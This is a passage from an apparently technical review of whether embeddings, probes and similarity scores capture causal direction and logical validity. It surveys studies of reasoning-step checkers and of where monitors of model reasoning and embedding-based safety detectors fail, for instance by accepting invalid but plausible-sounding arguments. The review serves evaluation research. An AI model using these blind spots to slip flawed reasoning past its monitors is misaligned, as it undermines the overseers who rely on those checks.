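Sharp and colleagues tested the vectors on 1,730 pairs of nouns. Half were causal, and the rest were related in other ways, such as "juice" and "grapefruit". Ordinary embeddings of the same text did little better than chance at ranking the causal pairs above the others, and the causal vectors did better. But the test never compared a pair with its reversal, so a symmetric score for whether two words are causally linked could have done just as well.

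They also ranked answers to 3,031 causal questions from Yahoo! Answers. The program used each question's wording to assign the cause and effect roles, so in "What causes X?" it treated X as the effect. A basic search method put the best answer first for 24.3% of questions. This rose to 34.6% with ordinary embeddings added, 31.3% with causal embeddings added instead, and 37.1% with both. Topical similarity had the largest weight in the combined model, so it was still useful for answering causal questions.

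Hosseini and colleagues tested causal direction by fine-tuning two early transformer models, BERT and SpanBERT, to read a passage with two marked phrases and decide which phrase was the cause. The markers always appeared in the same order, so they did not reveal which phrase was the cause, and no passage appeared in both the training and test data. The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1.

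| Method | Penn Discourse Treebank | EventStoryLine |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| BERT | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| SpanBERT | 0.86 | 0.71 |

Both models learned to identify the cause fairly well, although EventStoryLine had only 1,095 training examples and some training runs on it failed. The persistent errors mostly occurred when the two phrases were in different sentences or the text left their relation implicit. So much of the accuracy probably came from words such as "after" and "because" in the surrounding passage, which a bi-encoder given only the two phrases doesn't receive.

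### Explanations and related facts

A reason can be true and on topic without explaining the claim it is given for. *CLEAR-3K* (Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar, 2025) collects 3,008 school questions that pair an assertion with a reason. In one pair, the assertion is that the cerebellum coordinates movement and posture, and the reason is that the medulla oblongata controls coughing and sneezing. Both statements are true, but the second doesn't explain the first. In another pair, the assertion is that one of two angles on a straight line is 70° and the other is 110°. The reason given, that such angles always add up to 180°, does explain the assertion.

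The most useful comparison uses only pairs in which both statements are true. The reason explains the assertion in 1,177 of these pairs and doesn't in the other 718. Liu and colleagues asked 21 open language models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, whether each reason explained its assertion. Some larger models differed from smaller ones mainly in that they answered yes more often. The smallest Llama model accepted 12% of the real explanations and rejected 87% of the non-explanations, while the 70-billion-parameter version accepted 85% and rejected 64%. No model's answers had a correlation above 0.55 with the correct ones.

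To find out whether the models relied on relatedness, Liu and colleagues computed the semantic similarity between the assertion and reason in each pair, though they don't name the model they used for this. The table gives the averages for Qwen3-14B, with the number of pairs in brackets.

| | Model accepts the reason | Model rejects the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reason explains the assertion | 0.593 (938) | 0.557 (237) |
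| Reason doesn't explain it | 0.580 (169) | 0.547 (546) |

In both rows, the pairs the model accepted were more similar than those it rejected. Liu and colleagues ran their significance tests on synthetic data generated from another model's averages, but the published figures for Qwen3-14B are enough to rule out chance, with differences of 6.4 standard errors in the top row and 5.1 in the bottom row.

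They conclude that language models substitute similarity for causal understanding, which is a stronger claim than their data support. Real explanations are slightly more similar to their assertions than non-explanations are, by 0.031 on average, so even a perfect judge would accept pairs with higher average similarity. The differences within each row are better evidence, but a careful reader may also find a closely related reason more tempting as an explanation. A stronger test would change a pair's similarity without changing whether the reason explains the assertion.

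If the similarities follow bell curves, the same figures imply that a real explanation would score above a non-explanation roughly 61% of the time, and that a similarity gate with the best threshold would have a balanced accuracy of about 58%. Qwen3-14B reached 78%, so it must have used much more than similarity. But CLEAR-3K doesn't test direction, because Liu and colleagues never swapped the assertion and the reason.

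### Searching for effects instead of similar events

A similar problem arises in search when a user wants the consequence of an event and the collection contains many descriptions of similar events. In *Causal Retrieval via Semantic Regularization*, Shin, Choi and Hwang (2025) gave a standard retriever a sentence about a sulfide explosion in a factory. The correct effect was that the workers suffered eye irritation and suffocation, but the retriever returned a sentence about a fire at a production facility. Of the 50 retriever failures they examined, 44% were of this kind.

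Their own retriever, Cawai, has one encoder for causes and another for effects. A third encoder, frozen during training, supplies ordinary semantic vectors. Training pulls a cause's vector towards the frozen vector of its effect and away from the frozen vectors of other effects. A second loss term keeps the cause's vector close to the frozen vector of the cause itself. The effect encoder learns the same way, with cause and effect swapped. After training, Cawai scores a pair by comparing the cause encoder's vector for one text with the effect encoder's vector for the other.

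The table shows how often two retrievers ranked the correct effect first, with and without Cawai's training. The larger collection adds two million Wikipedia sentences.

| Retriever | 2,136 sentences | With Wikipedia added |
|---|---|---|
| DPR | 36.3% | 16.0% |
| DPR with Cawai | 36.8% | 20.4% |
| BGE-M3 | 42.2% | 22.1% |
| BGE-M3 with Cawai | 46.5% | 32.1% |

Cawai helped more in the larger collection, which had more misleadingly similar sentences. Its advantage over ordinary retrievers was also largest when the query and the answer shared few words. For "Why are clouds flat at the bottom?", ordinary DPR's top result was a statement that clouds sometimes aren't flat, while Cawai's was an explanation of how temperature and pressure at the cloud base turn vapour into water.

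The second training term keeps a causal vector close to the text's ordinary embedding. Shin and colleagues compare it to a method from causal inference that removes the influence of a common cause, in this case the shared topic, though they accept that the comparison doesn't fully fit the formal theory. Keeping the vectors close seems to preserve information about topic instead of removing it. Without the term, the DPR version's accuracy on the larger collection fell from 20.4% to 11.5%. The term more likely helps by stopping the encoders from losing general knowledge while they learn from fewer than 14,000 causal pairs.

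Cawai's score can change when the two texts swap places, but the test didn't require it to. The smaller collection had 2,136 sentences for 2,136 test pairs, so it apparently contained one possible effect for each cause and none of the causes. The retriever had to find the sentence causally linked to the query, but never had to reject a cause offered as an effect.

### A probe for causal direction

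Language models also compute vectors internally as they read a prompt. These hidden states may contain information about causes that is missing from the model's answer. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, looked for this information using questions from CLadder, a benchmark of short stories followed by yes-or-no questions about cause. The evidence in the story agrees with everyday belief in the commonsense items and contradicts it in the anti-commonsense items, as in an imaginary world where smoking prevents lung cancer.

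They ran each question through a model and recorded the hidden state at the last token. From the same run, they took the model's output answer, which was whichever of "Yes" and "No" had the higher probability as the next word. They paired each question with one that has the opposite answer. Then they fitted a linear probe to the hidden states from commonsense items only and applied it, without further training, to 80 anti-commonsense items.

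Across nine models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy was between 0.969 and 1.000, while the accuracy of the models' stated answers was between 0.350 and 0.525. Ding and Zhang conclude that the models encode the answer that the evidence supports but revert to common sense when they reply. Their paper is inconsistent about whether they chose the layer to probe using commonsense items or the test items. This probably matters little, since the probe's accuracy at two fixed layers was at least 0.919.

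The paper also describes its paired questions in two different ways. In one, the second question changes a word that flips the answer, such as "cause" to "prevent". In the other, it swaps cause and effect, so "Does smoking cause cancer?" becomes "Does cancer cause smoking?" Only the swap tests causal direction, because changing "cause" to "prevent" keeps smoking as the proposed cause and reverses only the sign of its effect. The main experiments seem to have used the swap, since the methods section describes it and an appendix lists 80 forward and 80 reversed commonsense questions.

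The probe's accuracy may not be comparable with that of the spoken answers. Several models have a probe accuracy of 0.994, which is possible with 160 questions (159 correct) but not with 80. Ding and Zhang therefore seem to have scored the probe on both questions in each pair and the spoken answers on only one. The probe may also have been separating forward questions from reversed ones, while the model was answering yes or no. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the probe's label is partly confounded with the question's format.

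A probe could tell forward questions from reversed ones by the order in which the story and the question mention the two variables. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) reports that hidden states encode order of mention in a simpler setting. Models read two facts, such as "Ruby eats the tuna" and "Simon eats the guava", and then a question about one of the people. Switching the question from one person to the other shifted the hidden state in a consistent direction. The direction stayed the same when the names changed and reversed when the facts swapped order.

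Ding and Zhang's own tests with reworded questions also suggest that the probe depends on the form of the text. Across five wordings, probes reached at least 0.95 accuracy when trained and tested on the same wording, but averaged only 0.672 when tested on other wordings. A probe trained on passive sentences scored 0.500 on the original wording, no better than guessing, though a probe trained on the original wording scored 0.838 on the passive sentences.

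### The control and the erasure test

Ding and Zhang checked whether the probe was flexible enough to fit any labels. They gave each type of cause-effect pair a random label, trained a new probe on those labels and tested it in the same way. Over 20 repeats, its average accuracy was between 0.64 and 0.69, depending on the model, and it never matched the real probe's accuracy. It could exceed 0.5 because 13 of the 31 types appeared in both the training and test data.

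The control makes simple memorisation an unlikely explanation for the real probe's score, but it can't rule out that the real probe relied on order of mention. Each question and its reversal had the same random label, so information about order couldn't help the control probe.

The erasure test removed one direction from the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the direction along which the hidden states of paired commonsense questions differed most. Over 30 pairs, this reduced the difference between the model's next-word probabilities for a question and its reversal by 96%. Removing a direction derived from nonsense questions reduced the difference by 32%, and removing a random direction changed it by less than 1%.

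So the direction affects what the model outputs next, but it may not represent causation. Ding and Zhang also tried LEACE, a method that removes everything a linear classifier could use to predict a label. LEACE reduced the difference by only 22%, which suggests that the first erasure mostly removed something other than the label. Moving the hidden states along the direction, instead of erasing it, changed the accuracy of the model's answers by no more than 2.5 percentage points.

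In another test, they took 42 questions that the model had answered wrongly and replaced the last layer's final hidden state with one from a commonsense question that it had answered correctly. This corrected 24 of the 42 answers, compared with 13 when the replacement came from a random question. But the last layer's final state alone determines the next word. The replacement therefore gives the model the other question's answer, so it's not surprising that the answer is often right.

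The best evidence for causal information in the hidden states comes from a separate set of questions that distinguish direct causes from common causes and mere correlations. Ding and Zhang rely on these questions more than on the original probe. On Qwen2.5-14B, the probe was right on all six types of question, with 24 questions of each type. But the model's own answers were also right on all of them, so this test shows no gap between the information in the hidden states and the model's answers. The probe also generalised unevenly. When Ding and Zhang left two of the types out of its training, its accuracy on one of them fell to 0.083.

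### Hidden states that depend on both texts

Even a perfectly accurate probe of these hidden states wouldn't show that a similarity gate has access to causal direction. By the end of a question, the model has processed the story, both variables and their order, much as a cross-encoder processes two texts together. A gate embeds the cause and the effect separately. The probe could therefore succeed even if the separate embeddings contained no information about which event caused the other.

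A direct test would be to train a classifier to pick out the cause from the separate embeddings of two sentences, then try it on events that were not in its training data. The test would also need a control in which the classifier receives only one embedding, because it could often predict a sentence's role without comparing the two. "The workers were injured", for example, probably describes an effect more often than a cause. None of these causal studies ran this test, though Huang and colleagues' success with entailment suggests that frozen embeddings may contain some causal direction too. Any such information might have little influence on the cosine, as Moghadasi found for sentiment.

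### Whether next-token training ignores direction

If language models never learned direction in the first place, no probe or comparison could recover it. Sahasrabudhe (2025), in *Reversal Invariance*, argues that the standard training objective, which rewards a model for predicting the next token, is "direction-blind". The argument starts from the fact that the probability of a text can be calculated from left to right or from right to left:

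P(x₁, x₂, x₃) = P(x₁) P(x₂ | x₁) P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) = P(x₃) P(x₂ | x₃) P(x₁ | x₂, x₃)

Sahasrabudhe proves that if we reverse every text in the training data and adjust the tokens and positions to match, we get an equivalent training problem with the same loss. The proof comes with no experiments.

The theorem is about reversing the whole training set, so it doesn't imply that a model trained on ordinary text will treat a claim and its reversal alike. Suppose the training data contain "smoking causes cancer" nine times and "cancer causes smoking" once. A model that learns these frequencies has an average loss of 0.33 per sentence, while one that assigns the two sentences equal probability has a loss of 0.69. Reversing the word order of all ten sentences leaves both losses unchanged. With either set, a model lowers its loss by learning which order is more common.

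Sahasrabudhe accepts that the data may supply a direction that the objective lacks, but still concludes that models learn correlations equally in both directions. That conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem. Sahasrabudhe also discusses the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" may fail to answer questions that require "B is A", a failure that wouldn't occur if the model had learned both directions equally.

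The prediction that forward and backward training should work equally well is only approximately right. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a similar proof that any fixed order of prediction has the same theoretical perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The proof assumes that the model captures the probabilities accurately, but one order may be harder for real models to learn. In *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024) found a small but very consistent difference in how well models predict the next token and the previous one, which they suggest comes from computational complexity. In *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), GPT-2 models trained on backward neuroscience papers had higher perplexity than forward models at all three sizes tested, though they did about as well on a neuroscience benchmark.

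Ding and Zhang's results are also hard to reconcile with the idea that models ignore direction. Their probe scored 0.994 on a version of Qwen2.5-7B without instruction tuning, so instruction tuning can't be the source of what it detects. Even if the probe detects only order of mention, the result shows that the hidden state distinguishes a question from its reversal. The symmetry that Sahasrabudhe describes is therefore different from that of cosine similarity, which is symmetric regardless of how a model was trained.

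### Learning from interventions

Ordinary text and records mostly describe what happened, and correlations in them can be misleading. If doctors give a drug mainly to the sickest patients, those who take it may recover more slowly than other patients even though the drug helps. An experiment avoids this by assigning the drug regardless of how sick people are. Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, tested whether a language model learns "causal direction", meaning whether an effect is positive or negative, from data from such interventions. The question given to the model always specifies which variable is the cause.

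Xun trained small models, with 25.7 million parameters, on artificial worlds described by numbers. In each of the 50 test worlds, two variables were negatively correlated, but raising the first increased the second. The models read a few records from each world and predicted what would happen if someone set the first variable to a given value. In the main comparison, every training question was about an intervention, and only the type of record varied. The table shows how many worlds the models got right.

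| Records provided | Correct sign | Close to zero | Wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Observations and interventions | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Interventions only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

Raising the share of interventional examples in training didn't help a model that received only observations. It predicted larger effects but still took their sign from the correlation. The model that received both observations and interventions had learned to use the interventions, but the observations kept it from doing so. When Xun removed the observations at test time, the model's average predicted effect rose from −0.09 to 0.56 times the true effect.

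The score of 41 out of 50 overstates what the third model learned. Every effect in the training and test worlds was positive, so a model that ignored the records and always predicted an increase would have scored 50. Xun found this bias toward positive effects in a test on 50 worlds adapted from CLadder, 27 of which had negative effects. The model trained only with interventions got the sign wrong in 24 of those 27.

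Xun then retrained the models on worlds with both positive and negative effects. The model trained only on intervention records predicted effects that averaged 0.74 times the true ones in worlds like those it had trained on, so it had learned to infer the sign from the evidence. For the model trained on observations as well, the figure was −0.06. On the CLadder worlds, even the model trained only on interventions was still biased towards positive effects. Interventional data can therefore teach a model the sign of an effect if the training examples include both signs and no observations are mixed in, but what the model learns may not transfer to unfamiliar worlds.

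## Telling valid reasoning steps from on-topic ones

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor that reads it has to check whether each step follows from the earlier ones. A step can be true and on topic without following from them. Neither the subject matter nor the plausibility of the conclusion shows which of the four arguments below are valid.

| | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
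|---|---|---|
| Valid | All labradors are dogs. All dogs are canines. So all labradors are canines. | All canines are dogs. All dogs are labradors. So all canines are labradors. |
| Invalid | All dogs are labradors. All dogs are canines. So all labradors are canines. | All dogs are canines. All dogs are labradors. So all canines are labradors. |

All four arguments contain the same words the same number of times, so a score based only on vocabulary can't distinguish them. The arguments in each column share a conclusion and one premise, but the two terms in the other premise are in the opposite order.

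The argument at the bottom left is invalid because its premises can be true while its conclusion is false. If "labradors" meant all dogs and a few cats, every dog would still be a labrador and a canine, but the cats would be labradors that aren't canines. An embedding model insensitive to word order will probably give "All labradors are dogs" and "All dogs are labradors" similar vectors.

### Several premises at once

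Validity is a relation between a conclusion and all of its premises together. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) applies this definition to derivations written by people. It represents each statement as a logical formula and accepts a step only if the premises the writer cited jointly entail it.

In the argument at the top left, neither premise entails the conclusion by itself. "All labradors are dogs" doesn't mention canines, and "All dogs are canines" doesn't mention labradors. A program that compared the conclusion with one premise at a time, judging only by logical form, would correctly label both pairs neutral. It would do the same for the invalid argument below. So even a perfect entailment model that takes order into account can't tell the valid argument from the invalid one if it compares sentences only in pairs. This problem is separate from symmetry and sensitivity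 to wording.

Averaging the premises doesn't help. If p₁ and p₂ are the premises' vectors and c is the conclusion's vector, scaled to length 1, the cosine between the conclusion and the average premise is

cos(c, p₁ + p₂) = (c · p₁ + c · p₂) / ‖p₁ + p₂‖

The numerator adds up the conclusion's similarity to each premise separately, and the denominator doesn't depend on the conclusion. No part of the formula represents what the premises imply together, and a sentence that repeats one premise can outrank a sentence that combines the premises.

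A program could instead embed all the premises as one text, so the model's layers could relate them to each other. But a bi-encoder's vector for the premises would then need to hold enough information to test every conclusion someone might draw.

### Similarity along a chain of reasoning

Guo (2025), in *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction*, tested whether similarity to the correct answer reveals that a solution is going well. The language model Qwen2.5-32B wrote step-by-step solutions to problems from MATH, a dataset covering seven areas of mathematics. After each step k, Guo computed

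sₖ = cos(average vector of the problem and steps 1 to k, average vector of the correct answer)

The averages are of a language model's internal token vectors, presumably from Qwen3-8B, which Guo used to inspect the solutions in the main study.

The similarity generally rose as the reasoning proceeded, even though the answer was only a short mathematical expression. But the curves for solutions with correct and incorrect final answers were too alike to predict whether a solution would end correctly. This result appears in an appendix as a plot, without an AUROC. An embedding model trained to compare texts might do better than these internal vectors.

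Averaging probably contributes to the failure. Mean solution length ranged from about 1,300 to 1,900 tokens across areas of mathematics, so a wrong sign may change only one token in more than a thousand, plus any in later steps that depend on it.

Guo's test also concerns correct answers rather than valid steps. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025), a survey of methods for checking reasoning, distinguishes a step's validity from its utility, which is its contribution to reaching the right answer. The survey cites a study in which invalid reasoning with a correct answer reached 51.8% on a set of olympiad-level problems. Some of the solutions Guo counted as correct may therefore contain invalid steps.

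Conditional entropy, which measures how uncertain a model is about the answer given the reasoning so far, separated Guo's two groups better than the earlier measure. It fell steadily in solutions that ended correctly, while in incorrect ones it often stayed level or rose, especially in the harder areas of mathematics. But Guo needed the correct answer to compute both measures, so a monitor couldn't use either in this form.

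Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, found the opposite trend. They used a small embedding model to compare each step with the reasoning model's own written conclusion, and similarity fell gradually from the first step onwards. Guo instead added each step to the text before comparing it with a bare answer. The direction of the trend depends on such choices, so a rising cosine isn't evidence of progress towards a correct answer.

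They also found that a small change to a reasoning step can make a model much less likely to reach the correct answer. They took conclusions that reached the correct answer, removed the sentences that stated it, and gave the remaining text to the model as its first reasoning step. In a second version, they changed the answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared. One model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, reached the correct answer 94.8% of the time with the original text and 28.5% with the altered one. They didn't measure the cosine similarity between the two versions, but it would almost certainly be high, since only a number changed.

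Some evidence points the other way. *Right Makes Might* (2026) compares ten attempts by Qwen3-4B at each of 1,000 mathematics problems, using the hidden state just before the model writes its answer. Two correct attempts at the same problem tended to have a higher cosine than a correct and a wrong one, or two wrong ones. However, correct attempts share an answer and wrong attempts often don't, so the high cosines may show only that the model is about to write the same answer, whatever reasoning led to it.

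Differences between correct and incorrect solutions also seem to appear late. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026), the hidden state changed about the same amount between the first and second steps in both groups, but the average cosine distance between the last step and the answer differed by 0.06. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) predicts correctness from how far hidden states move. On models trained to reason at length, replacing straight-line distance with cosine made the predictions much worse, and one cosine version often did worse than guessing. Apparently, much of the useful information was in the size of the movement, which cosine ignores.

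Exam marks reflect people's judgments of reasoning, so they can be used to test embedding similarity. Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer (2026), in *Testing the Validity of Embedding-Based Similarity and Clustering for Handwritten Physics Solutions*, transcribed 992 solutions from a thermodynamics exam and embedded them in nine ways. Solutions with more similar embeddings tended to receive closer marks, but the relationship was modest for every method. Further experiments with artificial solutions suggested that surface features strongly influenced the embeddings. Marks are an imperfect standard because two students can lose the same number of marks for unrelated mistakes, so even a perfect measure of the reasoning wouldn't always place their solutions together.

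### Scoring steps with embeddings

Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*, developed a set of automatic scores for reasoning, several of which use cosine similarity. To score a step h, one method finds the most similar sentence s in the problem and computes

alignment = [1 + the highest cos(h, s)] / 2

One method scores each step by its similarity to the problem, then averages the scores over all steps. A step copied word for word from the problem gets the highest possible score, 1, while a step that combines two sentences into something new usually scores lower. Another method embeds the whole problem and the whole solution and compares the two vectors. The embedding model was SimCSE, which Golovneva and colleagues trained further on reasoning chains, using deliberately damaged chains as hard negatives.

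The alignment scores were evaluated with Somers' D. For an error that is either present or absent, D is twice the AUROC minus 1, so 0 is chance performance and 1 is perfect. On six datasets with artificial errors, the alignment scores reached between 0.76 and 1.00. But each figure is the best result across several scores and kinds of error, including errors that cosine similarity is very well suited to detect, such as duplicated steps, which produced the perfect result. On five datasets where people had marked errors in the reasoning of language models, the best results were between 0.34 and 0.58.

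The thresholds didn't transfer between datasets either. For one similarity score, a threshold of about 0.95 would detect repeated steps in one dataset but flag almost every solution in another, including the undamaged ones.

### Checking steps by entailment

Prasad, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *RECEVAL*, replaced similarity with entailment. Their method, ReCEval, splits each step into short claims and treats one as the conclusion and the others as premises. It joins the premises into a single text, and an NLI cross-encoder estimates

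step score = P(the joined premises entail the conclusion)

In one example, a model reasoned that the moon is a kind of moon and Earth is a kind of planet, so both are planets. The whole step is on topic, but the premises don't entail the conclusion, so a good NLI model should give it a low score.

A step's second score is 1 minus the highest probability that its conclusion contradicts a statement in the problem or an earlier conclusion. For both scores, a solution gets the score of its lowest-scoring step.

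Prasad and colleagues compared ReCEval with ROSCOE on reasoning chains in which they had planted errors. The table gives Somers' D for three kinds of error. A hallucination here is content that the problem doesn't support. Each figure is for the best score in its group.

| Method | Hallucination | Negation | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROSCOE, alignment of steps with sentences | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
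| ROSCOE, similarity of larger units of text | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| ROSCOE, contradiction | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.16 |
| ReCEval, correctness | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.39 |

Checking for contradictions detected most negated steps but did little to detect hallucinations, because an unsupported claim usually contradicts nothing in the problem. An entailment check rejects such a claim because it also gives neutral pairs a low score. The cosine scores did fairly well on hallucinations, which often introduce new subject matter, but poorly on swaps. Even ReCEval's 0.39 on swaps corresponds to an AUROC of only about 0.70.

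Entailment's advantage was much smaller for errors that language models made themselves. On GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems, ReCEval scored 0.25 for logical errors, compared with 0.18 and 0.15 for the two groups of embedding scores. These are AUROCs of about 0.63, 0.59 and 0.58. For arithmetic errors, ROSCOE's alignment scores reached 0.44, compared with 0.24 for ReCEval's correctness scores. NLI models have little training in arithmetic, and Prasad and colleagues suggest using a calculator.

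ReCEval also used the scores to choose among 20 solutions that a language model had written for each GSM-8K problem. The model got 17.3% of the problems right without this selection. Choosing by ROSCOE's embedding scores raised this to 17.8%, and choosing by ReCEval's correctness scores raised it to 19.6%.

### Premises that nobody states

People and language models leave out premises that seem obvious. "Gravity causes orbits, so gravity causes the moon to orbit Earth" depends on the unstated premise that the moon orbits Earth. A strict entailment check rejects the step, although many readers would accept it. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that their method may work badly for reasoning that relies heavily on unstated knowledge.

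They therefore offer a looser score, which measures how much the premises help a language model to predict the conclusion:

gain = log [ P(conclusion, given the premises) / P(conclusion, given nothing) ]

If the premises raise the conclusion's probability from 0.01 to 0.10, the gain is ln 10, or about 2.3. A step with missing premises can still score well, partly because this looser score rewards plausibility, which the strict check was meant to exclude. For example, "The patient was given morphine" makes "The patient was in pain" easier to predict without entailing it.

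Translating the argument into formal logic doesn't remove the difficulty. A proof checker can confirm that a formal derivation is valid, but not that it matches what the writer meant. According to *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, a step that fails the formal check isn't necessarily a bad human inference, since the translation may be wrong or the dataset may cite the wrong premises for the step. The study therefore includes a manual review of the steps that still fail.

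### More recent step checkers

NLI models also have trouble judging validity when all the premises are available. Lee and Hockenmaier compared published results on REVEAL, a benchmark of commonsense reasoning. An NLI-style cross-encoder accurately judged whether steps agreed with the given information, but it was more than 10 points behind LLM judges on whether the steps followed logically. Cross-encoders' high scores on standard NLI benchmarks, where the premise is often a single caption, are therefore a poor guide to how well they check reasoning.

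*Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of choosing the premises for each check. GPT-4o-mini made all the judgments in the results below, so the differences come from which text it received and what it had to decide. Scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for sound and unsound steps. PRMBench contains mathematical reasoning, DeltaBench contains very long chains, and ClaimTrees contains artificial derivations from abstract rules.

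| Method | PRMBench | DeltaBench | ClaimTrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment from accepted claims only (ARES) | 0.640 | 0.708 | 0.903 |
| Entailment from all earlier claims | 0.596 | 0.699 | 0.491 |
| ReCEval, entailment within the step | 0.568 | 0.416 | 0.336 |
| ROSCOE, contradiction with the problem | 0.570 | 0.453 | 0.511 |
| LLM judge reading the whole chain | 0.643 | 0.381 | 0.628 |

You et al. didn't test ROSCOE's cosine scores. They argue that the ROSCOE and ReCEval methods they did test can't detect errors that depend on several claims at once, because these methods compare texts in pairs.

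In one ClaimTrees example, a step derives SG using the rule "AZ gives SG", which is not in the problem. The check within the step accepts this step because the step itself states the invented rule. The next step derives C6 from SG using a rule from the problem. A check that includes all earlier claims accepts that step because SG is now among the premises.

ARES rejects both steps. It estimates how likely the claims accepted so far are to entail a new claim, then adds that claim to the premises for later steps with that probability. It repeats this process many times and averages the scores. Since it almost never accepts SG, it has no basis for accepting C6.

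By the definition used here, though, the step from SG to C6 is valid because it follows from its premises, even though one of them was never established. ClaimTrees therefore applies a stricter test than validity, checking whether a claim has adequate support all the way back to the problem. A monitor usually needs this stricter test, since a valid step from an invented premise can still produce a wrong answer. ARES also has its largest advantage on this artificial dataset, where one error undermines everything after it. On PRMBench, it did no better than the LLM judge.

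### When models confuse validity with plausibility

An LLM judge can read all the premises together and in order, but it may still accept an argument because its conclusion sounds right, as people often do. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) tested ten language models on 1,280 syllogisms, which are two-premise arguments like those about the labradors. They filled each of 64 logical patterns with ten sets of terms, and wrote two versions of each combination, one with a true conclusion and one with a false conclusion. About 42% of the syllogisms were valid.

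The table shows how often Qwen2.5-32B judged validity correctly, first when it answered immediately and then when it wrote out its reasoning.

| Syllogism | Immediate answer | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible conclusion | 100.0% | 98.7% |
| Valid, implausible conclusion | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Invalid, plausible conclusion | 67.5% | 86.6% |
| Invalid, implausible conclusion | 98.0% | 100.0% |

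Bertolazzi and colleagues summarise the bias as a content effect. This is the average of two differences in accuracy, each between the cases where plausibility points to the right answer and those where it points to the wrong one:

content effect = ½ [ (valid plausible − valid implausible) + (invalid implausible − invalid plausible) ]

For immediate answers, the differences are 39.1 and 30.5 percentage points, which average to a content effect of 0.348. A value of 0 means that plausibility made no difference, and 1 means that it determined every answer. Written reasoning reduced the effect to 0.096. In Qwen3-14B, a model trained to reason at length, the effect fell from 0.213 to 0.014.

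Bertolazzi and colleagues looked for a cause inside the models by recording the hidden state just before each answer. They subtracted the average state for arguments the model classified as invalid from the average for those it classified as valid, and named the result the validity direction. They computed a plausibility direction the same way, using statements the model classified as true or false.

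The cosine between the validity and plausibility directions was 0.53 to 0.64 in Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, according to a figure caption, though the main text gives a range of 0.48 to 0.64. This cosine compares two properties inside a model, whereas a similarity gate's cosine compares two texts. At a cosine of 0.6, moving a hidden state one unit along the plausibility direction also moves it 0.6 units along the validity direction. Directions for two unrelated judgments had cosines between −0.17 and 0.13 with the validity direction, so the overlap doesn't simply come from asking the model a question with two possible answers.

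The overlap between the plausibility and validity directions affects the models' answers. Adding or subtracting the plausibility direction in certain late layers often reversed a model's judgment about validity, and doing the same with the validity direction often reversed its judgment about truth. Models and prompts with a larger overlap also tended to show a larger content effect.

Part of that correlation may come from the method, because Bertolazzi and colleagues grouped the arguments by the model's answers rather than by their actual validity. The accuracies for Qwen2.5-32B imply that about two thirds of the arguments it immediately called valid had plausible conclusions, compared with little more than a third of those it called invalid. The difference between the two groups' averages therefore partly reflects plausibility. But this can't explain all of the correlation, which was about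 as large when the model wrote out its reasoning, even though its answers then depended much less on plausibility.

That result also means the overlap can't fully explain the content effect, since written reasoning reduces the bias without separating the two directions. Written reasoning may help because the model works through the premises before it answers, but Bertolazzi and colleagues leave the question open. They suspect that the overlap comes from training data in which most valid arguments also have true premises, so one property rarely appears without the other.

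A linear probe for validity could fail for the same reason. If its training examples are mostly valid arguments with plausible conclusions and invalid arguments with implausible ones, it can score well by detecting plausibility. An ordinary test set would hide the problem, much as Frias's unbalanced test set hid what embeddings encode about negation. Qwen2.5-32B's immediate answers were 99% correct on those two kinds of argument, but only about 64% correct on valid arguments with implausible conclusions and invalid arguments with plausible ones. A developer therefore needs to test a probe on all four kinds to find out what it has learned.

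Removing the bias doesn't necessarily make a judge accurate. Bertolazzi and colleagues added a vector that moved Qwen2.5-32B's hidden states away from those typical of judging plausibility. This reduced the content effect of its immediate answers from 0.348 to 0.072, so its mistakes were spread more evenly between plausible and implausible conclusions, but accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%.

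For a monitor, the most dangerous of the four cases is an invalid argument with a plausible conclusion, because a human reader is also likely to miss it. Qwen2.5-32B accepted 32.5% of these as valid when it answered immediately, compared with 2% of invalid arguments with implausible conclusions. Written reasoning reduced the 32.5% to 13.4%, but the model then has to generate a chain of reasoning for every step it checks, which loses much of the speed of an immediate answer. The study covers only syllogisms and models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, so the rates could be quite different for larger models and ordinary arguments.

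## Similarity-based detectors for unsupported answers and harmful requests

Developers use embeddings for at least three kinds of safety check, and symmetry is a problem for only one of them. When a check compares an answer with a source document, the source must entail the answer, but the answer need not entail the source. Symmetry is not a problem when checking whether several answers to the same question agree, because agreement is mutual, or when filtering harmful requests, because the filter classifies a single text. All three checks can still fail because embeddings track wording and topic more strongly than meaning.

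### Checking an answer against its source

A chatbot that answers from retrieved documents sometimes makes claims that the documents don't support, which researchers call hallucinations. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, distinguish answers that contradict the source from answers that add information that can't be verified from the source, even if it's true. The symmetry of similarity scores is a problem only for the additions, which include converse errors.

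Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, set detectors to catch about 95% of unsupported answers and measured how many supported answers they wrongly flagged. The main detector averages three scores, each of which is higher for more suspicious answers:

cosine score = 1 − the highest cos(answer, document)

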